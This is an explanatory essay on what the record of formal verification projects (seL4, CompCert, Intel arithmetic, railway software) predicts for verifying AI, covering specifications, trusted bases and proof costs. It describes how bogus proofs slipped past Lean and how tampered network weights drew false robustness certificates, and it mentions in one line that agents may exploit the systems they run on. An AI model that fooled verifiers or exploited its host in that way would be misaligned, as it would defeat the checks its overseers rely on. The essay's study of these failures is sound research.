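# What the industrial history of formal verification predicts for verifying AI

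## What does it mean to verify software, and what would it mean to verify an AI?

Formal verification means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input the specification covers. A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) lists the ingredients of such a proof: a property, a formal model of the program, and an environment for it to run in. Engineers have formally verified an operating-system kernel (seL4), a C compiler (CompCert), arithmetic circuits and train controllers. Most software is reviewed and tested before release but never formally verified.

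AI has raised interest in formal verification, partly because people want firmer assurance about AI systems than testing gives, and partly because AI agents have become good at writing proofs. Whether the industrial record applies to AI depends on what a proof about ordinary software establishes, and on what exactly a proof would be about in the case of an AI.

### A proof about a tiny program

The guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, includes an exercise in which readers write a function that returns the larger of two integers, along with its specification. One answer looks like this.

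```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (c: int)
  ensures c >= a
  ensures c >= b
  ensures c == a || c == b
{
  if a >= b { return a; } else { return b; }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the specification, which requires the result `c` to be no smaller than `a`, no smaller than `b`, and equal to one of the two. The line inside the braces is the program.

A tester who runs the function on 3 and 5 and gets 5 has learned only that it works for that pair. With 32-bit integers there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, and a computer trying a billion of them every second would need about 585 years. The proof covers every pair with two cases. If `a` is at least `b`, the program returns `a`, so the first and third lines hold immediately, and the second is the condition that sent the program down this branch. If `a` is smaller, the program returns `b`, which is larger than `a` and equal to itself.

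Testers often try to choose inputs that together run every line of the program at least once. The paper *seL4*, which reports the kernel proof, shows that such tests can still miss bugs. It gives a fragment of C that divides `x` by `y` if `x` is smaller, and `y` by `x` otherwise. Two tests can run every line and take every branch without failing, yet the program divides by zero whenever the larger number is zero. The paper counts two bugs, one per branch, but either branch can also overflow, because dividing the most negative integer by −1 gives a result too large for the type. Anyone trying to prove the fragment free of errors under the full rules of C would be unable to finish the proof because of that case, even if they hadn't thought of it beforehand.

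The specification can be wrong too. Without the third `ensures` line in `Max`, a program that returns |a| + |b| would pass, since that sum is never smaller than either number. Gaps like this are easy to miss. *Verification with Dafny*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, specifies a function that puts two numbers in order. It initially requires only that the first output be no larger than the second, and points out that a program that always returns 0 and 42 would satisfy this. It then requires each output to equal one of the inputs and calls the result fully specified, but a program that returns its first input twice, such as 5 and 5 when given 5 and 3, would still satisfy the specification.

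The specification of `Max` determines the correct output for every input. Proving that a program meets such a specification establishes functional correctness, which means the program does exactly what its specification describes. This is a stronger property than never crashing.

The specification for a large system is often a complete abstract description of it. The proof then shows that this description allows every behaviour of the detailed system, a relation called refinement. In the abstract description of seL4, the scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run. A more detailed version picks threads by priority and gives them turns. It refines the abstract description because the abstract scheduler could have made every choice it makes. The C code refines the detailed version, and therefore the abstract description too.

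### How people find proofs

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking proofs. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are the best known. The user directs the argument step by step, and the software fills in routine detail and produces a complete proof in a very plain internal language. A small component, the proof checker, then accepts or rejects the finished proof. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's checker, explains that the checker is kept separate so that users have to trust only it, not the larger program around it. The *seL4* paper estimates that an independent checker for its own proof would take a few hundred lines of code. Proof assistants can handle almost any property a mathematician can state, but every hard step requires ingenuity from a person or, lately, a machine.

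Model checking replaces the argument with exhaustive search. The engineer describes a system as a set of states and the moves between them. At a level crossing, for example, the gate is up or down and the train is far, near or on the crossing. Starting from the initial state, the tool follows every possible move until no new states turn up. If it never reaches "gate up, train on the crossing", this proves that the system as described can't get there. If it does reach that state, it prints the path that led there, which engineers find very useful. Large systems are hard to check because every additional on/off component can double the number of states, so thirty of them allow more than a billion.

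Dafny turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver that looks for values that would violate the specification. If Z3 can show that there are none, the program is verified without anyone having to write a proof. Dafny verifies `Max` this way. Loops are harder. In the Maryland notes, Dafny rejects a correct function for finding the smallest element of an array until the programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop (here, that the current candidate is no larger than any element examined so far). A rejection can mean that the code is wrong or that the solver failed to prove correct code, and according to the Dafny guide, it can be difficult to tell which. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the underlying trade-off: restricting the mathematics makes reasoning easier to automate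 but less general.

### What a proof takes for granted

Even the proof of `Max` depends on Dafny to translate the program into logic correctly, Z3 to check that logic correctly, the compiler to preserve the program's meaning, and the processor to compare numbers correctly. These are all part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it appears to mean. The trusted base also includes the specification.

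seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out such a list for the kernel. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, hardware that works as the formal model predicts, and devices that don't overwrite the kernel's memory behind the processor's back. The proof that secrets stay secret leaves out timing, so an attacker who learned a secret by timing the kernel would contradict no theorem. Another page from seL4 warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A short list of assumptions is still a large gain, because reviewers can concentrate on it instead of on thousands of lines of C.

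The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, called it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker". Seven months later, in July 2026, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers, got past both Lean's checker and Nanoda, an independently written one (Openwall, 2026). Lean had a flaw that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement (Lean, 2026). Nanoda had an unrelated flaw, and a single proof could exploit both. Lean's developers fixed their bug within days.

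A shortcut can enlarge the trusted base without the user noticing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual marks of approval beside a bogus proof a few lines long. The proof uses a method that runs compiled code and accepts the result as true. For one unusual request to cut up a piece of text, the compiled code returned the whole text, while Lean's logical definition gives an empty one. This is a contradiction, from which any theorem can be proved. The checker itself was sound, and users could see the dependence on compiled code by asking Lean to list the axioms behind the "proof".

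Both cases took deliberate effort, and an honest proof would be unlikely to hit such a bug. But the Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends its strictest checks for both. According to the manual, someone must still read the theorem after those checks and decide whether it states what they wanted.

### Three things that "verifying AI" can mean

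"Verifying an AI" can mean verifying the trained model, the conventional software and hardware around it, or code that an AI writes. Proofs exist for all three, so progress on one can be mistaken for progress on the others.

A trained neural network is a long calculation whose numbers, the weights, come from training. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that this is not a program in the usual sense, and that correctness needs a precise definition before formal methods can apply. Researchers can define local robustness, for example, which means that the network's answer stays the same for every input within a set distance of a chosen one. Most proofs of local robustness treat the network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers round those numbers.

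A single step of a network can show the difference. In exact arithmetic, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use, never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran it in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the result fell from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used that kind of rounding to produce false guarantees from a robustness checker that had been formally proved correct. In a network that reads handwritten digits, Murray added a million to every value in one layer and subtracted its effect in the next. The two changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, and the checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In rounded arithmetic, they leave large errors. For 24 of the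 certified images, Murray found another image within the guaranteed distance that the running network classified differently, although its overall accuracy had barely moved (98.33% against 98.40%). The same search found no failures on untampered networks at the standard distances, so the practical danger is small when the weights haven't been tampered with. But the checker could not distinguish the two situations, because its proof applied only to a model of the network in exact arithmetic.

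Sound software doesn't guarantee a sound model either. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017) presents Certigrad, a system for training neural networks with a machine-checked proof of functional correctness. It took only 7% longer per pass through the data than the standard tool TensorFlow. Training software is about as close to the model as conventional software gets, but the proof doesn't establish whether the trained network is any good. If the training pictures are mislabelled, Certigrad will correctly train a network to mislabel pictures. The seL4 theorem is even less informative about what runs on top of the kernel. It is designed to cover user programs that are benign, buggy or malicious, so it would hold whatever an AI on that machine was trying to do. Such proofs are valuable for containing an AI, but they don't show that the AI is safe. *AI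 Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification partly because agents may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems they run on.

For AI-written code, the best example is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. A program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so others are needed beside it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another AI agent tested the code with more than 105 million automatically generated runs and found no memory errors in the verified part. The agent did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the conventional software that every compiled Lean program relies on, and it crashed the library through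 an archive reader that nobody had verified. The proof held up well where it applied, but it would have been equally valid if a person had written the code, so it is not evidence about the agents themselves or what they will write next.

Software verification tools don't automatically transfer to neural networks either. Manino and colleagues gave eight leading software verifiers 912 small problems built from neural network code, much of it single functions and layers. These verifiers compete on tens of thousands of C programs, including device drivers, but on the neural network problems they averaged 11% correct verdicts and 3% incorrect ones.

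### How a historical record can support a prediction

Arguing from seL4 or CompCert to AI is arguing by analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), such an argument starts with accepted similarities between two systems and concludes that they probably share a further one. These conclusions vary in strength, and a long list of similarities doesn't make one strong. *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse's principle that the known similarities must be causally related to the predicted one.

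For verification, this means finding the conditions that accompanied past successes, checking whether they hold for each kind of AI target, and asking whether they caused the successes. The seL4 proof used Isabelle and the CompCert proof used Rocq, but nobody would expect a project to fail because it used Lean. Small size is more likely to be a cause, because a larger program has more places where a proof can break. The *seL4* paper explains that a fact about a shared data structure must remain true whatever the kernel does, even when it runs code that should not touch that structure.

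Studying only successful projects can mislead, since abandoned projects may have met the same conditions. A condition that did matter can also stop mattering once there is a substitute for it. For example, Kleppmann forecasts that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream because expert proof-writing was too expensive for most software and language models are about to make it cheap. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to defining the specification, so the forecast is most convincing for systems whose specification people already know how to write.

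## What did the successful verification projects have in common?

Engineers tend to credit successful verification projects to the same four conditions: a small trusted core, a precise specification, stable interfaces and serious consequences if the system fails. All four came up when Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 practitioners for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025). These descriptions are loose enough to fit almost any success in hindsight, so each condition needs a test that a project could fail before it can support a prediction.

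- The trusted core is small if the code that could break the proved property comes to about 10,000 lines or fewer, the size at which the *seL4* paper calls full verification feasible.
- The specification is crisp if two competent people who see an input and the system's response would agree on whether the specification allows it.
- The interfaces are stable if the inputs a system accepts, and the promises other software relies on, change more slowly than engineers can repair the proof. The code behind the interface may change faster.
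- The cost of failure is high if a single plausible bug could cost the owner or the users more than the proof does.

### seL4 and CompCert in numbers

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so any bug in it can do unlimited damage. seL4 is a kernel with only 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, because it leaves almost everything else, including device drivers, to ordinary programs.

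seL4's proof of functional correctness came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle script and took about 20 person-years. Roughly nine went into tools, libraries and other groundwork, and 11 into the proof specific to seL4. Specifying, prototyping, writing and testing the kernel took about two and a half person-years. The team expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take six person-years, which would make kernel and proof together about twice as expensive as an ordinary kernel. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) gives a less favourable ratio of about five times the cost of good conventional engineering, though still less than full high-assurance certification.

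Proving that the detailed design refined the abstract specification led to roughly 300 changes in the specification and 200 in the design, and about half of these fixed real errors. Proving that the C code refined the design then exposed another 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16 of them.

CompCert translates C programs into assembly code. Its specification fits in a sentence: the generated code must behave as the meaning of the source program prescribes. Sandrine Blazy, who co-developed CompCert, put it this way in an interview with ETAPS, a federation of computer science conferences. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that any safety property proved about the source code then holds for the compiled code too.

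CompCert's 42,000 lines of Coq consist of about 6,000 lines of compiler, 4,000 lines defining the languages involved and 32,000 lines of proof, according to Donaldson (2026). The project later grew to 50,000 lines and four person-years of work, according to *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011). By 2016 it had reached 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, a survey of 32 systems by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2026).

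CompCert took much less effort to verify than seL4, although the compiler is nearly as long as the kernel. Part of the gap is probably an illusion, because a line of Coq usually does more than a line of C. The structure of the two programs probably matters more. CompCert works in about 20 passes, and each pass only has to preserve a program's meaning from one language to the next. Its developers could prove each pass correct almost independently and then combine the proofs. The parts of seL4 depend heavily on one another, and 80% of the effort in the first refinement step went into invariants that the whole kernel has to preserve.

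Researchers testing compilers with randomly generated programs found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. In six years of processor time, they found none in the verified parts of the CompCert compiler. However, the programs CompCert compiles run 10–20% slower than optimised output from GCC.

### A kernel designed around its proof

The seL4 team designed a new kernel with the proof in mind instead of trying to verify an existing one. Its developers first wrote prototypes in Haskell, a programming language that makes a function's effects on shared data explicit. The proof engineers imported each prototype into Isabelle and reported what was hard to reason about, and the developers changed the design in response. Once the design settled, the developers rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed. The proof covers the C code, so nobody has to trust that translation.

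Several design decisions made the proof smaller:

- The kernel doesn't decide how programs share out memory. It hands free memory to an ordinary program, which sets the policy, so the proof only has to show that the mechanism is safe.
- The verified version runs on one processor and ignores interrupts while kernel code is running, except at a few chosen points. There it drops what it is doing, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again. This avoids reasoning about two pieces of kernel code running at once.
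- The programmers gave up some features of C, including `goto`, calls through function pointers and taking the address of a local variable.

When a proof got stuck, the proof engineers could also ask for different code. The team calls this freedom essential to finishing on time.

Some of the difficulty only moved outside the kernel, where somebody still has to write a correct memory manager and correct drivers. But the team had deliberately built a general-purpose kernel, so it could reuse the part it had proved. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, ran seL4 in test flights. According to Klein and colleagues, professional attackers with full control of a Linux system on board could not break out of it to affect the rest of the helicopter.

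### The four conditions in six cases

The other well-known successes come from hardware, transport and cloud computing. At Intel, Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) made formal verification the main check on the part of the Core i7 processor that carries out its basic operations, and dropped coverage-driven testing of that part. Their paper, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, describes symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on symbols that can each stand for 0 or 1, so one run can cover a huge number of inputs. According to the slides *Chips with Confidence*, Intel has since applied such methods to the arithmetic of virtually all its processors, and Centaur, IBM and AMD have used similar ones.

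Line 14 of the Paris Métro and a shuttle at Roissy airport both run without drivers. Engineers built the safety software for both with the B method, starting from an abstract model and refining it step by step into code, with a proof at each step. Huang and colleagues describe the shuttle in detail, including a rule that a stretch of track counts as occupied whenever something cuts a sensor beam at its edge.

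Experts surveyed for *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) name Airbus among the successful industrial users of formal methods for flight software. Huang and colleagues give figures for Lockheed Martin, which verified software for its C-130J transport plane. Amazon Web Services verified parts of s2n, its software for encrypting internet connections.

| Case | Small core | Crisp specification | Stable interfaces | High cost of failure |
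|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Yes: 8,700 lines of C | Yes: full abstract description | Partly: the team kept adding features | Yes: a kernel bug can compromise everything above it |
| CompCert | Yes: about 6,000 lines of Coq | Yes: preserve the program's meaning | Yes: C changes slowly | Yes, when compiling critical software |
| Intel arithmetic | Partly: one block of the chip, but thousands of operations | Yes: a published standard for floating-point numbers | Yes: old programs must keep running | Yes: a flaw in silicon is hard to repair |
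| Roissy shuttle | No: 158,000 lines | Yes: rules about track and trains | Yes: fixed line and equipment | Yes: trains could collide |
| C-130J | No: 350,000 lines | Yes, for the functions proved | Probably: certified software changes slowly | Yes: an aircraft could crash |
| Amazon s2n | Yes: 700 lines | Yes: published encryption standards | Partly: the code changes often, the standards rarely | Yes: attackers could read customers' data |

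All six projects had a precise specification, and failure would have had serious consequences in each. They varied much more in size. The Roissy software is 18 times as long as seL4, yet the interactive part of its proof took only about 50 person-days. Its engineers generated much of the code with refinement tools, and its logic consists mostly of simple yes-or-no facts about track and trains. Huang and colleagues caution that the method doesn't suit software built on continuous calculation or general floating-point arithmetic. Line count is therefore a poor measure of whether a proof is feasible, unless the systems being compared are of the same kind.

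A precise specification can also leave out properties that matter. Intel had been verifying arithmetic since the Pentium bug of 1994, but proofs that a chip computes the right answers don't show that it keeps data secret. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) used symbolic simulation to look for leaks of secret data in the part of the processor that does arithmetic, and found potential leaks that nobody had known about.

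### What practitioners and surveys add

Brugger and colleagues analysed 29 of their 30 interviews. Asked when verification is worthwhile, 22 interviewees mentioned how critical the software is, and 11 said that it needs well-defined requirements. Only six mentioned size and complexity, and four mentioned code that stays fairly stable. Interviewees could mention only what they thought of in an hour's conversation, so a low count is weak evidence that something doesn't matter. For example, twelve raised proof maintenance as a problem elsewhere in the interview, which suggests that stability matters more than the four mentions imply.

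Of the 32 systems that Huang and colleagues surveyed, 19 are compilers, operating systems or libraries, which run or support other programs. They found that programs with complicated internals but simple inputs and outputs seem easiest to verify. Apart from research prototypes, they found no application with a verified graphical interface. Systems that interact a lot with the outside world also tend to change more often, so this pattern could reflect unclear specifications, unstable interfaces or both.

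Verification usually takes less effort than it did in the landmark projects. Of the 24 systems for which the survey lists a figure, 13 took two person-years or less. At the other extreme, the reactor protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station took 250 person-years.

Three further conditions arguably belong with the usual four, and one of them is automation. iFACTS, a set of tools for British air traffic controllers, has 250,000 lines of code, and its verification produced 152,927 conditions to prove. An automatic prover proved 98.76% of them. No team could have done that by hand at seL4's rate, although the iFACTS proofs focused on a weaker property, the absence of run-time errors such as division by zero. Automation also brings problems. Donaldson reports that at Amazon, proofs for a verified authorisation engine, which decides who may access what, became more brittle as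 the code grew and eventually delayed deployments.

The successful projects may also have had expert teams in common. Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said that verification takes a lot of expertise, and Huang and colleagues call this the key obstacle, because each project needs at least one expert. In the 2020 survey, 71.5% of the 130 respondents blamed engineers' lack of training for slow adoption, while 26.9% blamed cost. The respondents were leading researchers in formal methods, many of whom teach the subject, so they may overestimate the importance of training. Still, a team may need only a few experts. The iFACTS engineers had one week of formal training, and Huang and colleagues report that people from varied programming backgrounds learned the notation easily. One respondent to the 2020 survey stressed the need for a "local champion", someone inside the company who argues for the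 method and overcomes resistance.

Regulators can help by giving credit for proofs. The highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, requires a formally verified design, and several kernel projects aimed for it. Lockheed Martin worked towards an aviation software standard. But regulators give this credit inconsistently, and 46.9% of the 2020 respondents complained that certification processes don't properly integrate formal methods. Not every project needs the credit. Amazon used its proofs to show customers how it establishes security, and no safety regulator has to approve an Intel processor before it goes on sale.

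### Were the conditions necessary?

All this evidence overrepresents successful projects. Huang and colleagues included only systems that people had both verified and deployed, and they acknowledge that published papers usually report successes. Brugger and colleagues recruited mainly through professional contacts, and 17 of their 30 participants develop the tools they use. They did ask about failures, and the answers show why failed projects are hard to count. When a proof becomes too difficult, teams often remove requirements from the specification or simplify the code. Three interviewees had verified a simplified model instead of the real system. A project that misses its original goal can therefore be recorded as a success because it met a smaller one.

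Selection also hides what happens to projects after they are completed. Many of the projects that Huang and colleagues first considered ended on completion or soon after because they were purely for research. Huang and colleagues could confirm that 21 of the remaining 32 were still in use or under development.

One way to correct for this is to look for systems that met the conditions but had no proof. The closest comparison is with other kernels in the L4 family, to which seL4 belongs. They are also around 10,000 lines long, do much the same job and would do similar damage if they failed. One of them, Pistachio, took about six person-years to develop. When the seL4 team published its results, no other general-purpose kernel had a comparable proof. Unlike the other L4 projects, seL4 had proof engineers from the start who could influence the design.

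Proof assistants are an even more awkward case. Their checkers are small, the rules of logic specify them precisely and hardly change, and a flaw can undermine every result that depends on them. Yet respondents to the 2020 survey cited Isabelle as a system that people consider reliable even though formal methods had not been used to assess it, and Lean's checker turned out to have a flaw in 2026. Verifying a prover is clearly feasible, since Klein and colleagues list two verified ones, Milawa and Candle, but most users rely on other provers.

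Garavel and colleagues also asked whether engineers can design trustworthy systems without formal methods, and 37.7% of the experts answered "definitely" or "probably". In fifteen comments, respondents pointed to systems that people already trust, such as aircraft. Another respondent regretted that researchers had probably missed the chance to apply formal methods to medical devices, where failures can be serious.

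So the four conditions are not sufficient. The main thing they leave out is competition from testing, redundancy and long experience. Verification has to offer more than these do, at a price someone will pay. Donaldson, who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, switched to random testing because it could immediately find real bugs in programs of millions of lines. One of Brugger's interviewees said that the field needs "better arguments" that proofs are better than tests.

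The opposite check is to look for projects that succeeded without one of the conditions. It gives a different answer for each.

Verification requires a precise specification of the property to be proved, but not of everything the system does. Attempts to specify and verify other Unix-based kernels in full had only partly succeeded, so the developers of ExpressOS, a mobile operating system, proved seven security rules instead. They then examined 383 known vulnerabilities and judged that their design would prevent 364 of them.

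Small size is necessary only for some kinds of proof. Sizewell B, iFACTS, the C-130J and the Roissy shuttle all had more than 100,000 lines of code. Their teams coped by proving a weaker property, automating more, using simpler logic or, at Sizewell, growing to 95 people. Size matters a great deal for deep proofs that people write by hand. Klein and colleagues' explanation is that the length of a seL4 proof grew roughly with the square of the number of definitions in its statement, so twice as many definitions meant about four times as much proof. A wider study found this pattern in only about 50 of some 200 collections of Isabelle proofs, but software verification was especially common among the collections that fitted it best.

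The core also has to include everything that could break the property. Researchers proved that the core of CoCon, a website for managing conference papers, does not leak confidential information. But during the second conference that used it, a privacy bug appeared in the web interface, which nobody had verified.

CoCon also shows that a verification project can succeed when the stakes are modest. The two conferences that used it had about 70 and 110 users, and the proof took only three person-months. Researchers will verify such a system because the problem interests them. High stakes help explain why companies pay for proofs, but they have little bearing on whether a proof is possible.

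Stable interfaces help with the proof, but seL4 was verified without complete stability. Its proofs had grown to more than 600,000 lines by 2017 as the team covered more properties and kept up with new features. Engineers on s2n and iFACTS also found that re-verification took much less work than the first proof. Stability can matter more for adoption than for the proof. EiffelBase2, a fully verified library of basic data structures, works, but most Eiffel programmers still use the unverified original because their existing code depends on it. ExpressOS had the same problem with older software.

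Expertise seems more necessary than a small core, stability or high stakes, at least for projects that began before AI could write proofs. Sizewell succeeded without a small core and CoCon without high stakes, but Huang and colleagues describe no project that succeeded without people who already knew how to verify software.

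## Where did their specifications come from?

Few of the teams behind these projects had to define correct behaviour from scratch. Most took their definition from a published standard, a programming language's definition, or an industry's safety rules. Others proved only properties that any program should have. The seL4 team could use none of these for most of its kernel's behaviour, so it wrote its own specification while designing the kernel.

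### Published standards

IEEE 754 is the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for numbers with a fractional part. A computer stores such a number with a limited number of binary digits, so the exact sum of two stored numbers often falls between two numbers the computer can store. Under the standard's default rule, the computer must return the nearer of the two. If both are equally near, it returns the one whose last binary digit is 0.

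Let F be the set of numbers that the 32-bit format can store, and let x and y be two of them. The result r must satisfy three conditions, in which x + y means the exact sum:

```
r is in F
for every f in F:   |r − (x + y)| ≤ |f − (x + y)|
if another f in F is equally near:   the last binary digit of r is 0
```

In words, r is the closest number to the true sum that the computer can store, and a tie goes to the neighbour with the even significand. Between 16,777,216 and 33,554,432, for example, the 32-bit format can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives an exact sum halfway between two of them, and the result rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 3 also produces a tie, which rounds up to 16,777,220. Separate clauses cover sums too large for the format, infinities and the sign of zero.

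The three conditions don't mention carries, gates or clock cycles, so they apply to any adder, and they allow only one result. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows several for some input. Correct rounding is strong. The standard leaves chip designers a few small choices, such as whether to check for an extremely small result before or after rounding, which affects when the chip raises a warning flag.

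Cryptographic standards are often just as definite. HMAC, one of the standards behind Amazon's s2n, attaches a tag to a message so that the receiver can detect tampering. Its definition fits on one line:

```
HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))
```

Here H is a hash function, K is the key padded to a fixed length, `opad` and `ipad` are fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Two programmers who follow this formula correctly will compute the same tag for the same message. A proof that the code follows the standard doesn't show that the standard is secure. Huang and colleagues list security as a separate property that the s2n proofs covered. Internet protocols take more work to formalise because the documents that define them are mostly in English and describe long exchanges between machines.

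### The meaning of a language

CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the compiler's main theorem in full. Whenever the compiler translates a source program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the compiled code is one of the possible observable behaviours of the source program. The theorem allows several behaviours because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression.

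Because of the condition about errors, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so users have to run CompCert to find out whether it accepts theirs. The theorem also gives no guarantee for programs whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. It covers only the steps after the compiler has parsed the source text and before the assembler turns the output into machine code.

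The theorem is short because it relies on mathematical definitions of C and the assembly language. The C standard is a long document in English, and Blazy said at ETAPS that defining a realistic meaning for C was one of the first challenges. The seL4 team also had to define C's meaning, so it modelled the language on the 1999 standard and added assumptions about the GCC compiler and the ARM processor. If GCC interprets an ambiguous passage of the standard differently from the team, the proof may not hold for the compiled kernel.

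Definitions like these can contain errors. PowerPC processors reserve a fixed number of bits inside an instruction for a constant, but Silva and colleagues recount that CompCert's model of the processor set no limit on the constant's width. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction that no PowerPC could encode, and its theorem would still hold. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues report in *IronSpec* that the random testing that found no errors in CompCert's verified code also exposed two bugs caused by gaps in its specification.

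### The rules of the railway

Railways have long kept trains apart by dividing the track into blocks and allowing only one train in each. The rule is easy to write in symbols:

```
for all trains t and u, if t ≠ u:   block(t) ≠ block(u)
```

In the B method, engineers make a rule such as "no two trains may occupy the same block" an invariant of the abstract model and prove that every operation preserves it. For example, suppose the rule holds and a train moves into another block. The move can break the rule only if that block is already occupied, so the rule still holds afterwards if the model permits the move only when the block is empty.

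Connecting the rule to the equipment is harder, because the software receives sensor readings rather than the trains' actual positions. The Roissy engineers took the cautious approach of treating any cut beam as a sign of an occupied track. If something other than a train blocks the beam, a shuttle stops when it could have kept moving.

Safety rules of this sort don't require trains to run. A controller that held every train at its platform forever would never put two in the same block. A requirement that something eventually happens is called a liveness property. Huang and colleagues list one transport system whose proofs also covered liveness, the control software for a Dutch tunnel.

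### Properties that need no knowledge of purpose

Whenever a program reads element i of an array a, the position must exist:

```
0 ≤ i < length(a)
```

A tool can generate this condition for every array access without knowing what the array is for. It can do the same for divisions, which need a nonzero divisor. This is largely why the iFACTS software had so many conditions to prove.

Some of these conditions still come from a public document. The C standard lists many operations that programs must avoid, such as shifting a number by too many places, and the *seL4* team proved that the kernel performs none of them. The team also proved that the kernel never reads through a null pointer or writes past the end of an array, two common sources of security flaws. The functional correctness proof includes these guarantees, so they needed no separate project.

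A program can satisfy generic properties without doing its job. For example, a program that stops immediately will never read outside memory. Huang and colleagues' survey lists a stronger property, functional correctness, for 19 of its 32 systems, and the equivalent property of preserving a program's meaning for four compilers. The other nine systems are listed with narrower properties, such as security or safety.

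### How the seL4 team wrote its own

The seL4 team could draw on earlier L4 kernels, but seL4 managed memory in a new way, and no standard described how the kernel should respond to each request. The Haskell prototype helped the designers decide, because it could run real user programs on simulated hardware and let them try out a decision before anyone proved anything about it. The proof engineers then wrote the abstract specification, which describes what the kernel does. They used the prototype, imported into Isabelle, as a second specification that describes how the kernel does it.

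The project's own figures show how small a share of the effort went into writing the specification:

| Work | Approximate effort | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4 person-months | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Haskell prototype, including design and testing | 2 person-years | 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| Setting up the translation of the prototype into Isabelle | 3 person-months | 13,000 lines of Isabelle |
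| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years | 165,000 lines of Isabelle |

The proof took about 33 times as much effort as the abstract specification. If the prototype and its translation count as specification work, the ratio falls to about four. That is probably too low, because much of the work on the prototype was design that any kernel would need.

The specification still contained errors after four months. In a 2009 presentation, NICTA, the Australian research organisation that ran the project, reported about 150 bugs in the specification and 160 in the C code. The proof exposed the specification errors because refinement compares two descriptions of the same kernel, and a mistake in either can cause a mismatch. The proof would still have succeeded if both descriptions had contained the same misunderstanding.

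A specification that is easy to write can still take a lot of work to satisfy. The blog microkerneldude calculates that seL4 needed 34 lines of proof for every line of specification, and argues that the size of the specification affects the effort more than the size of the code. The ratio was 68 for CertiKOS, another verified kernel, and 9.5 for Ironclad, whose developers used an automatic prover. Staples and Jeffery (2014) found that in nine projects connected with seL4, effort rose in proportion to the length of the proof. Leaving a decision open in the specification, as the seL4 team did with the choice of which thread runs next, can therefore save a lot of work.

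The specification also has to match what programmers expect from the kernel. According to Sison, in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, nobody has yet formally proved that seL4's abstract specification delivers the behavior described in the English reference manual. The proof is difficult because some requests have to wait. A program that asks to receive a signal makes one request and gets one answer. In between, the kernel puts that program to sleep, handles any number of unrelated events, and wakes it when another program sends the signal. The proof has to join all these steps and show that none of the events in between changed anything the waiting program relies on.

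*Closing the Kernel-Userland Gap*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that no published operating-system project has proved that a request works as the manual describes when it has to wait on another program. Sison expects the first such proofs for seL4 soon. Until then, anyone proving a program correct on top of the kernel has to assume that its requests work as described. This assumption is easy to overlook because the kernel already has a proof of functional correctness.

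### Errors that survived the proof

The best-known study of such errors is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs, of which two were in specifications, three in the verification tools and eleven in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. They found none in the verified protocols, although comparable unverified systems have many bugs there.

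One of the specification errors concerned repeated requests. A network can deliver the same message twice, and a server that receives the same "add 1 to the counter" request twice should add only 1. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the altered system still passed verification.

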